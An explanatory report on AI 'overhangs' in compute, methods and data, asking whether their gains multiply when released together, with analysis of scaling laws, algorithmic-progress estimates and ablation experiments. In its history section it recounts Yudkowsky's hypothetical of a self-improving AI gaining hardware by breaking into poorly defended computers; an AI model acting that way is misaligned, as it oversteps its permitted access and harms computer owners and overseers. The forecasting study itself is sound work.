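# When unused compute, methods and data for AI are released together: do the gains multiply?

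## What an overhang is and what it means for several to be released at once

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by showing it examples, having it make predictions, measuring the error and adjusting the numbers so that its next predictions are slightly better. A large training run repeats this step for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The quality of the trained network depends on three inputs. Compute is the arithmetic that the chips carry out. Methods are the design of the network and the recipe for training it. Data is what the network learns from, which for a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) is mostly text and code.

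An *overhang* is an input to AI progress that is available but that developers do not yet fully use. Its *release* is the moment when they start to use it and the effect shows up in what AI systems can do.

A hardware overhang is computing power that exists or is cheap before the software that could exploit it has been written. Chess gives a clear example. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post by hippke, reports that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's playing strength on an ordinary 486 PC from 1994. So a PC capable of matching Deep Blue was on sale three years before the match, but nobody had yet written the program it needed.

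An algorithmic overhang is a set of better methods that people know, or could easily find, but have not applied at scale. Suppose a university group shows on small networks that a new training rule halves the compute needed for training, but the big developers keep the old rule because they would lose months if a large run failed. Until one of them switches, the new rule is an algorithmic overhang. A data overhang is useful training data that exists, or that someone could make cheaply, but that no one yet trains on. An example is decades of test records stored on an engineering firm's own servers.

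### Loss, scaling laws and orders of magnitude

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. Large modern runs take more than 10^25. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude; one order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. In pretraining, the early stage of training, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. If the model always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter, its loss would be about 1.39. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss below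 a certain floor. The part of the loss above that floor is called the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to actual training runs, that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or data. In its simplest form it reads

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the floor, and A and α are constants that come out of the fit. Take α = 0.05 purely for illustration. Ten times the compute then leaves about 89% of the reducible loss, and a further ten times leaves 89% of what remained. Equal *factors* of compute buy equal proportional cuts in the reducible loss, which is why people in the field talk about a method as "worth 4 times the compute" and hardly ever about how many FLOP it saves.

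### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect machine intelligence to rise extremely quickly from modest to far superhuman, and some of them were overhangs. Processors then ran at two billion steps a second, compared with perhaps a hundred for a neuron, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into thought. Whoever found the right software could use that speed immediately. He also counted people's inefficient use of the experimental data they had already gathered as an overhang.

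The same post contains an early argument that one release makes another more valuable. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it planned would take fifty years. It then gets vastly more hardware, which he called a "resource bonanza", by breaking into poorly defended computers or renting them. He argued that even if 10,000 times the compute made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement to its code would run on 10,000 times the hardware and so count for more. He compared this with piling up uranium, where the reaction sustains itself past a certain mass even though the physics of each neutron stays the same.

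That argument assumes that an improvement to the code brings the same percentage gain on the big system as on the small one. The improvement counts for 10,000 times more only if this is true, and it is in doubt when several overhangs come into use together. A trick that helps a small system can be useless to a large one, or the reverse, and the post has no measurements that bear on this. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar limit to the wider forecast, since he doubted that anyone could predict the course of such a takeoff mathematically in quantitative terms.

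Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the hardware part of the idea "computing overhang" in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*: if the software for general intelligence arrives late, there will already be many cheap computers that can run it. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with figures from a 2010 report by US presidential science advisers. Solving a benchmark production-planning problem became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms.

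Dividing a known total into two factors always gives factors that multiply back to it, so this split is not evidence that gains from hardware and methods multiply in general. It does not show whether the 2003 algorithms would also have given a 43,000-fold gain on the machines of 1988. A forecaster would need to know that to predict the combined effect of a faster chip and a better program.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Overhangs make recalcitrance low. He thought there might be a hardware overhang, meaning that by the time someone writes human-level software, enough hardware already exists to run vast numbers of copies of it. There might also be a "content overhang" of material,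 such as the internet, that the new system could absorb as soon as it could read well. He thought an overhang of ready-made algorithms was also possible, though perhaps less likely. Bostrom therefore considered overhangs in all three inputs: compute, data and methods. He expected software gains to come on top of hardware gains, but he did not work out whether the two would add or multiply.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the forecasting group AI Impacts, uses the term more narrowly, only for the case in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. If the software came before cheap hardware, AI Impacts pointed out, the first powerful AI would be very expensive and would stay rare for a while. This definition is about *running* finished systems, while much of the later discussion is about *training* them, and the hardware needed for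 each can differ. A developer might own enough chips to run a million copies of a model but too few to train a better one.

### Confusion over the word

By the 2020s the term had so many meanings that a forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised people to avoid it or define it at every use. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and received different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement is meaningless unless the methods are specified. The post's best candidate for a standard definition was that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

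"Algorithmic overhang" is worse, because writers use it in opposite senses. Some use it to mean that hardware is ahead and algorithms are the bottleneck, which others call a hardware overhang. Bostrom used it to mean a stock of algorithmic improvements waiting to be used. From here on, this report uses Bostrom's sense, because only that sense fits the pattern of the other terms, in which the adjective names the thing in surplus.

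### Why an input would lie unused

An obvious objection is that people tend to use valuable things. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant asked why a human-level AI that could read at enormous speed would not already have read most of the internet on the way to that level. Likewise, if extra chips are cheap and helpful, a developer will have bought them long before the last piece of software is ready. The objection has held up for text, since language models took in much of the public web while they were still far below human ability at most tasks. The content overhang that Bostrom described therefore came into use gradually and early.

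Another participant in the reading group suggested that the ability to use the resource might arrive suddenly, either because weaker systems cannot read at all or because the right algorithm has nothing in common with earlier ones. But the same person recognized that the sudden ability would then need explaining, and the overhang would no longer explain anything by itself.

This seems right, and it means that anyone who claims an overhang exists has to explain why the input stayed idle. For example, the program that would have made the 1994 PC a match for Deep Blue took many years of work on chess algorithms. Money or conviction can also be missing. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020 at an estimated training cost of about $5 million, which is little for a large technology company, and some observers expected projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later, no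 public project had come close to that scale in compute, though the money for larger runs was available.

### Seventeen or a hundred and twenty

Suppose three overhangs come into use in the same year. The price of compute falls by a factor of ten, so the same budget buys ten times as many FLOP. Developers adopt a training method worth four times the compute, meaning the old method would have needed four times as many FLOP to reach the same loss. They also get a dataset worth three times the compute in the same sense. Each figure gives the effect of one change with everything else held fixed. How much does a developer gain by using all three in one training run?

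If the gains multiply, together they are equivalent to 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 times the compute of the old run. If they add, each contributes only its increment over the original 1, and the total is 1 + 9 + 3 + 2 = 15. A joint gain of 60 would be *sub-multiplicative*, smaller than the product of the separate gains but still far above the sum. A gain of 200 would be *super-multiplicative*. The gains might even partly cancel, for example if the new dataset mostly taught the model what the new method had already let it learn from the old one.

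How much it matters whether the gains add or multiply depends on how they are measured. With the illustrative scaling law from above, a factor of 17 cuts the reducible loss by about 13% and a factor of 120 cuts it by about 21%. The gains can also be measured in time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend, by the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to cover the same ground. If methods, data and hardware together had been improving by a factor of ten a year (again a round number for illustration), a jump of 17 would be worth about fifteen months and a jump of 120 about twenty-five. The difference between adding and multiplying would then be about ten months of ordinary progress, which is less dramatic than the raw factors suggest. Even the larger jump would be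 far below the jumps of more than ten years that AI Impacts found to be rare in the history of technology, with around five verified cases.

Ten months can still matter, because people who test a new system for dangerous abilities, or who write the rules for its use, rely partly on what the last system could do. A sudden jump leaves them less time to notice the change and respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in a few years and hard-to-reverse decisions come in quick succession. Even without that scenario, two years' worth of improvement that arrives in one step leaves no intermediate systems to learn from, whereas the same improvement spread over two years would provide a series of them.

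For that to happen, the gains have to multiply and the releases have to coincide, two conditions that arguments about overhangs often conflate. Researchers can test whether the gains combine to 17, 120 or something else by training models with each improvement alone, then with all of them, and comparing the results. Training runs can't settle how often releases coincide, which depends on history, probability and the reasons that inputs lie idle. Either condition can hold without the other. If the gains multiply fully but the cheap chips come in one year, the method two years later and the dataset two years after that, the total is still 120, but it comes in tenfold, fourfold and threefold steps, with time to adjust after each. If all three arrive in the same month but largely duplicate one another, the jump is not much bigger than the cheap chips would have produced alone.

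## Why effective-compute accounting multiplies gains

Forecasters usually assume that gains like the 10, 4 and 3 above multiply to 120. Part of this is uncontroversial because it only counts operations. Training compute is the developer's budget times the number of operations a dollar buys. At a round 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $100 million buys 10^25 FLOP. If chips become ten times cheaper per operation, the same money buys 10^26 FLOP, and doubling the budget as well buys 2 × 10^26.

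The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which compute must increase for the old method to match it, and *effective compute* is training compute times that gain. A run of 10^26 FLOP with a method worth a factor of 4 therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Better data can be counted the same way. A dataset worth a factor of 3 brings the total to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 12 times the compute actually used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies this accounting to the whole field. It multiplies the growth from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

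This second step assumes more than the first. Multiplying the compute by a gain of 4 only restates the definition of that gain, and no experiment could contradict it, as long as the 4 comes from the run in question. It becomes an empirical claim when a forecaster measures the 4 in one setting and uses it in another.

A method's gain may be measured at one scale of compute and used at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single number such as 4 is the value of f at one amount of compute. Suppose researchers measured a gain of 4 on runs of 10^25 FLOP, and cheap chips then let everyone use 10^26. If the gain there is still 4, effective compute has risen 40-fold. If it has shrunk to 2, the rise is 20-fold, and if it has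 grown to 6, the rise is 60-fold. All three totals equal the increase in compute times the gain at 10^26, but only in the first case could researchers have calculated the total beforehand from the separate measurements.

The setting can also differ in what else the developer has changed. A dataset worth a factor of 3 with the old training method might be worth only 2 with the new one, if the two overlap. Combined with the new method's factor of 4, the joint gain is then 8, not 12. If researchers add improvements one at a time and measure each on top of the last, the factors always multiply to the right total, for the same reason that the hardware and algorithm factors had to multiply to the full production-planning speedup. Factors measured separately may not multiply to the right total, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the joint gain from several improvements fell well short of the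 product of their separate factors.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that separate gains multiply if capability depends on the efficiency of methods, A, and training compute, T, only through the product A × T. A factor of 4 then has the same effect whether it comes from chips or from methods. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a new method shifts the line to the left without changing its slope. If the new line is instead steeper, the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the compute-equivalent gain, widens as compute grows.

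### Estimating the gain from past models

The cleanest way to measure a gain is to train the old and the new method at many sizes and compare them. That is expensive at the sizes developers care about, so most estimates come from statistics on models that already exist. The best-known is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with their losses on standard test texts. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for N, the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D, the amount of training data:

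L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A is a fitted constant. They then replaced N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" dataset, each of which grows by a constant percentage every year as methods improve. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the yearly growth rates of the two effective quantities. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year.

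Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a gain of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues got that last figure by multiplying the two gains, so it isn't evidence that the gains multiply. They pointed out that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data, and that the extrapolation ignores any dependence of the gains on scale. They also tried versions of the formula in which the exponents α and β change over the years, so that a new method can be worth more on large runs than on small ones. These versions predicted models left out of the fit about as well as the preferred version did, so they could not tell from the data whether the factor was constant or changing.

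The rate is also uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and Ho and colleagues widened the range to between 2 and 22 months in the conference version.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection than noisy data. The 2024 model assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year. In reality, some labs have better methods than others, and a lab decides how much data and compute to use partly based on how good its methods are. Suppose one lab's methods are good enough to produce the leading model with a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs a huge one. Large datasets will then appear to help very little, because the labs that use them have worse methods. The model attributes the unexplained improvement to the passage of time, which is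 how it represents progress in methods, so it overestimates the rate of that progress.

The error can also run the other way, if the labs with the best methods tend to have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations with moderate correlations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% in the earlier case and 16.5% in this one. One piece of evidence suggests the rate is overstated. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so an error of that size would inflate the rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. If the whole growth rate, and not only the part that runs through data, were nine times slower, the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold.

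The objection applies directly to joint releases. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better methods and larger runs have tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The more often releases coincide, the harder it is to tell from historical data what each would have contributed alone.

Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but his own estimate went up. In February 2026, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, he put the combined gain from methods and data at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 paper's estimate, this figure includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. He thought better data might account for much of the gain. Someone who uses the factor of 10 for "methods"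 and then multiplies by a separate factor for data would therefore count the data twice.

Other estimates are scattered across and below this range. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a total gain of only 7.5 to 11 times to methods shared across the industry, while the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with similar halving times of six to eight months, but one is an estimate for training compute, one is an informal guess by the head of an AI company, and one is a calculation from the price of using finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*,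 finds an order of magnitude between the lowest and highest estimates he compared. The quantities represented by the 4 and the 3 in the running example are therefore hard to measure.

### What a factor of 120 is worth in years

If the separate factors are right and multiply, the cheap compute contributes 1 order of magnitude, the method 0.6 and the dataset 0.48, for a total of 2.08. Dividing this total by the number of orders of magnitude the field normally gains in a year converts the jump into years of progress.

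In the older estimates, the compute of notable models grows 4.1 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, and methods improve 3 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates give about 12 times a year, or 1.09 orders of magnitude, so a factor of 120 equals 1.9 years of growth. Cunningham and colleagues give a more recent range of 4 to 5 times a year for training compute, although they warn that data since 2024 are scarce. The table combines the middle of that range with Ho's best guess for methods and data, and with each end of his interval.

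| Compute, growth per year | Methods and data, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Time to grow 120-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 3× | 12× | 23 months |
| 4.5× | 10× | 45× | 15 months |
| 4.5× | 2× | 9× | 26 months |
| 4.5× | 50× | 225× | 11 months |

The faster ordinary progress is, the less time it would take to match a given jump. A forecaster who believes that methods improve tenfold every year should therefore be less impressed by a sudden fourfold improvement than one who believes they improve twofold a year.

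### Inputs multiply, capability adds

All the quantities so far have measured inputs, directly or indirectly. People care about what the resulting systems can do, and gains in capability combine differently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI systems) into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach with results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit does not use compute. Any relation between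 the index and compute therefore has to be found in the data.

The relation is roughly logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's work a slope of about 6.5 points for each factor of e (about 2.7) in training compute, or 15 points for each factor of ten. In the running example, the compute then adds 15 points, the method 9 and the dataset 7. All three together add 31, exactly the sum of the separate gains, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. That is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

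The slope is hard to estimate. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated it within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe, so that differences in methods would not distort it. The three slopes implied that methods had been improving 5-fold, 4-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the family. A flatter slope means that extra compute accounts for less of the observed rise in capability and better methods account for more. They also assumed that better methods raise the line without changing its slope, and said they had too little data to test this.

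The recent rise in the index gives a rough check on the growth rates in the table. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. At 15 points per factor of ten, this corresponds to effective compute growing about ninefold a year, far below the 45-fold in the table's second row, so either something in that row or the slope must be wrong. The row may overstate the growth of training compute. Ho remarked in his newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, methods and data would account for most of the ninefold growth. At 14 points a year, the 31 points from the joint release equal a little over two years of progress.

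If the same three releases come years apart, the index rises by 15, then 9, then 7 points, for the same total of 31 as when they come together. With constant factors, releasing them together changes only how suddenly capability rises. On this accounting, the dataset adds 7 points whether or not the other two have arrived. The word "multiply" easily obscures this because it suggests that the three overhangs make one another more powerful.

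The combination is worth more than its parts only if the inputs interact, meaning that having one raises the compute-equivalent gain of another. Suppose the method is worth a factor of 6 on the larger runs instead of 4. The joint gain is then 180 instead of 120, and the index rises by an extra 2.6 points, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. So even a method that becomes 50% more valuable adds little compared with the 31 points the inputs would add without interacting.

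Releasing interacting inputs together raises the final total only if an input would otherwise lose value while it waits for the others, for example because a newer method replaces it before enough compute is available to exploit it. If developers keep every improvement they have adopted, the extra gain from the interaction arrives with the last input, so a staggered release reaches the same final total as a joint one.

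### The same release on different scales

The choice of output measure can make a release without any interaction look additive, multiplicative or neither. The table below shows the effect of constant factors of 10, 4 and 3 on three measures. The loss figures use the illustrative scaling law from the previous section, with α = 0.05. The last measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score, so the horizon grows exponentially with capability. The table uses their conversion and average slope for a model that starts with a one-hour horizon.

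| Measure | Cheap compute alone | Method alone | Dataset alone | Sum of the three | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | −11% | −7% | −5% | −23% | −21% |
| ECI | +15 points | +9 points | +7 points | +31 points | +31 points |
| Time horizon | +190 minutes | +80 minutes | +60 minutes | +330 minutes | +1,110 minutes |

The three improvements in the example don't interact, but some measures could make it look as if they do. Judged by loss alone, they could seem to get slightly in one another's way. On the time horizon, the combined gain is more than three times the sum of the separate gains, which could be mistaken for a powerful synergy. The ECI looks additive only because of the scale Epoch chose for it. Cunningham and colleagues, for convenience in their equations, define capability as the exponential of the ECI, and on that scale the same three gains multiply again.

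Raw benchmark percentages are an even worse measure, because whether the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains depends on where the model starts. Epoch gives ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep curve, so a model at 130 on the index should score about 4%. Separately, the three improvements would add roughly 44, 17 and 11 percentage points, or 72 in total, but together they would add about 93. A model at 150 already scores 72%, and any one of the improvements would take it most of the way to 100%. Together they can add only 28 points, less than half the sum of their separate gains.

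Researchers can avoid most of these illusions by converting the joint result back into compute. They estimate how many times its original FLOP the old method would have needed, on the old data, to match the new system. They then compare that factor with the product of the factors measured for each input separately. Any difference between the two then comes from the inputs rather than the units of measurement.

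The compute-equivalent gain still depends on the level of performance researchers choose to match. In image classification, Epoch AI found that estimates of how fast methods improved varied about tenfold between easy and hard targets. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so new methods seem to matter little, but it might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one. METR, which tests AI systems, describes a similar limit in the cost of running finished models. Newer models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense. When the old method cannot reach a result with any amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite, and there is no product of separate gains to compare it with.

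## Experiments in which combined gains fall short of the product

Few researchers have published experiments that measure improvements both separately and together. Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct one for language models. They trained tiny Transformers (the network design behind almost all current language models) with 3.6 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text.

In one study, researchers started with a modern recipe and replaced one component at a time with an older version. For each altered model, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the altered versions could reach. An older activation function, the simple rule that each unit of the network applies to its input, raised the compute 1.17-fold. An older way of telling the network the order of the words raised it 1.44-fold. Returning the normalization step, which keeps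 the numbers inside the network in a steady range, to its older position raised it 1.87-fold, and returning that step to its older, more complex form raised it 1.09-fold. An older schedule for the size of the adjustments made to the network during training changed the compute by less than 5%.

If these gains multiplied, a model with all four components in their old versions would need 3.55 times the compute of the modern one. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, the factor was only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

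Both results fall short of the product by a factor of about 2.7, but the second shortfall repeats the first. Replacing the LSTM with the old-style Transformer gives a gain of about 6, and that same factor is part of both the predicted gain of 21.7 (3.55 times about 6) and the measured gain of 7.9 (1.33 times about 6). The wider comparison therefore adds no information about whether gains multiply.

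The size of the shortfall is also uncertain because it depends on how the gains are measured. Gundlach and colleagues got 1.33 and 7.9 by training each recipe at many sizes, fitting a scaling law to each and reading the gains off the fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, they report in a footnote. The gains for most of the single components also came from individual runs, because they had no fitted curves. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between 2.7 and 3.55, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of 1.3.

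There are other reasons to prefer the 2.7. The fitted curves use only runs of 10^16 FLOP or more, while a loss of 5.3 takes about 10^15, so the 1.33 comes from extending the curves beyond their data. It also oddly implies that moving the normalization step back to its old position would lose more efficiency than reverting all four components. The footnote compares 5.9 with a predicted 21.7, but that prediction includes the factor of 6 from the fitted curves. On the individual runs, the step from LSTM to old-style Transformer is worth only about 2.2, so the product falls to 7.8 and the shortfall is again a factor of 1.3.

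### Removing a part is not the reverse of adding it

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run far worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the modern gearbox and electronics. Someone who judged progress in engines by that test would overestimate it, and a similar test would overestimate progress in gearboxes. Likewise, one old component in an otherwise modern neural network may do more harm than a full set of old components that suit each other.

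They call the gains sub-multiplicative, which is right for gains measured by removing parts from the new system. A release of overhangs runs the other way, since developers start from the old system and add things to it. Suppose there are two new parts, A and B. Write T₀ for the compute the old system needs to reach some target, T_A and T_B for the compute it needs with one new part, and T_AB for the compute it needs with both. The joint gain is T₀/T_AB. Removing each part from the new system gives the factors T_B/T_AB and T_A/T_AB, and adding each to the old one gives T₀/T_A and T₀/T_B. All four factors multiplied together give

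(T₀/T_AB)²

which is the square of the joint gain. So if the product of the removal factors is too high, the product of the addition factors must be too low. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| | Old system | One new part | Both new parts | Product from removing | Product from adding | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that need each other | 200 | 160 | 100 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 2 |
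| Parts that duplicate each other | 200 | 110 | 100 | 1.21 | 3.31 | 2 |

The result from Gundlach and colleagues looks like the first row. The identity no longer holds exactly with four parts, but if the engine explanation is correct, each method would give only a small gain when added alone to the old recipe, and all four together would give more than the product of those gains. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against multiplying gains from removal tests, which are common in machine learning, but poor evidence that methods released together reduce one another's gains. It may even suggest that they increase them.

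### Adding methods to an old recipe

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2, an older design, for 50,000 steps with and without three improvements: a normalization step called LayerNorm, a newer way of encoding word order, and FlashAttention, which arranges part of the calculation to suit the chip. They measured each gain by how many fewer steps the improved model needed to reach the plain model's final loss.

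| Model size | LayerNorm | Word order | FlashAttention | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.06 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| 110 million | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

The joint gains are only about 5% and 6% below the products. FlashAttention saves time but carries out the same calculation, so its true factor on this measure should be 1. The measured factor of 1.06 in the smaller model suggests that errors of about 6% are normal in this experiment, and the shortfalls are no larger than that. The two methods' gains effectively multiplied almost perfectly. The joint gain nearly halved in the larger model, so model size mattered far more than any interaction between the methods.

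Overlap is much clearer in an older experiment from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six published extensions of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. They scored each program on 57 games, with 0% for random play and 100% for a human expert, and took the median. DQN scored 79%, versions with one or two of the extensions scored between 117% and 164%, and Rainbow scored 223%. If five of the extensions had added as many points to Rainbow as they did to the earlier programs, it would have scored about 298%, even without the sixth. So on this measure the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and smaller still than their product.

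Game scores are not compute-equivalent gains, however, and Rainbow looks stronger when its results are converted into training effort. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play, whereas a full run took 200 million, so its components together reduced the frames needed about 29-fold.

The experiment also suggests how gains can overlap. One extension, double Q-learning, corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Adding it to DQN raised the score from 79% to 117%, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Another extension had already confined Rainbow's predictions to between −10 and +10. Actual rewards often added up to more than 10, so Rainbow underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suspected that this limit had removed the problem double Q-learning was designed to fix.

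Double Q-learning thus fits the second row of the table of invented numbers, because adding it helped a lot but removing it did little harm. Other parts of Rainbow overlapped much less. Removing either of two extensions caused a large drop in performance. One replays the most instructive experiences more often, and the other learns from several moves at a time. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) found that which extension helped most depended on the starting program and the games. The discount for overlap therefore depends on what the other methods already do, so a forecaster can't give each method a fixed one.

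### What the nanoGPT speedrun can and can't show

The longest public record of methods added one after another is the nanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) documents. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records up to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) lists the record as of May as 81.2 seconds (1.35 minutes).

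METR attributed a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas that contestants adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. These factors multiply to roughly 31. Gains measured one on top of another always multiply to the combined gain, and nobody has tested most of the ideas separately on the original 45-minute program.

The contest also selects for gains that don't overlap. A contestant whose method duplicates an earlier one sees no improvement and has nothing to submit. METR warns that the list of records leaves out failed ideas, and there may be a great many of them. The team behind the May record ran dozens of failed experiments before it saved 0.6 seconds.

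Some gains still overlapped where one tool replaced another. In November 2024 a contestant cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes with FlexAttention, a tool for computing how the parts of a text relate to one another. In 2025 another contestant replaced it with Flash Attention 3, which does a similar job, and estimated in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* that this saved about 3 seconds. Testing each tool separately on the original program and multiplying the results would probably count much of the same saving twice.

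The speedrun does contain something close to a joint release. It has a second track for a larger model, and most of the progress there came in essentially one step, when contestants carried over the methods they had accumulated on the small track. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach found the total gains on the two tracks remarkably similar. Jordan reports that the October 2024 recipe, applied to a model about twelve times larger than the one in the contest, matched a GPT-2 replication on a reading test at 2.5 times lower cost. The recipe's speedup in the contest was about 3.5-fold at the time. The measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but methods developed on one model kept much of their value when applied together to another.

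### Gains that apply to different things

In forum debates about these measurements, one participant compared successive gains in methods to a farm's harvests. A farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after does not produce a thousand times as much fruit. Cheaper chips lower the cost of every later training run, so those gains build on one another. According to this argument, however, many improvements in methods help only with the models and tasks of their day. For example, a strict filter that picks the best web pages may help a small model, but a later, larger model needs more text than the filter lets through.

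Another participant replied that most well-known improvements still beat what they replaced at larger scales, and cited measurements showing that gains had accumulated over several years. The sceptic agreed that some do, but estimated that refinements to the Transformer had produced only about a fivefold gain in six years when compared directly. They disagree mostly about how many gains last.

The farm analogy matters for a joint release in two ways. First, suppose the new method in the running example lets a model learn programming with a quarter of the compute, and the new dataset lets it learn medicine with a third. No single ability then needs only a twelfth of the compute, so multiplying the two gains is meaningless. Second, timing matters more than it did in the previous section, where a staggered release reached the same total as a joint one as long as developers kept every improvement.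 If methods go out of date within a few years, those released together can all be used in the same model, while some of those released years apart never will be.

A related debate in early 2026 was about which gains to count. One side argued that, apart from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm had produced perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. It attributed much of the remaining progress to data and engineering, and argued that engineering gains must run out because no chip can exceed its rated speed. Critics replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of more than forty innovations, and that one they left out, a training rule called Muon, gave about a twofold gain by itself. The research team answered that its study stopped in 2023, before Muon and several of the others existed.

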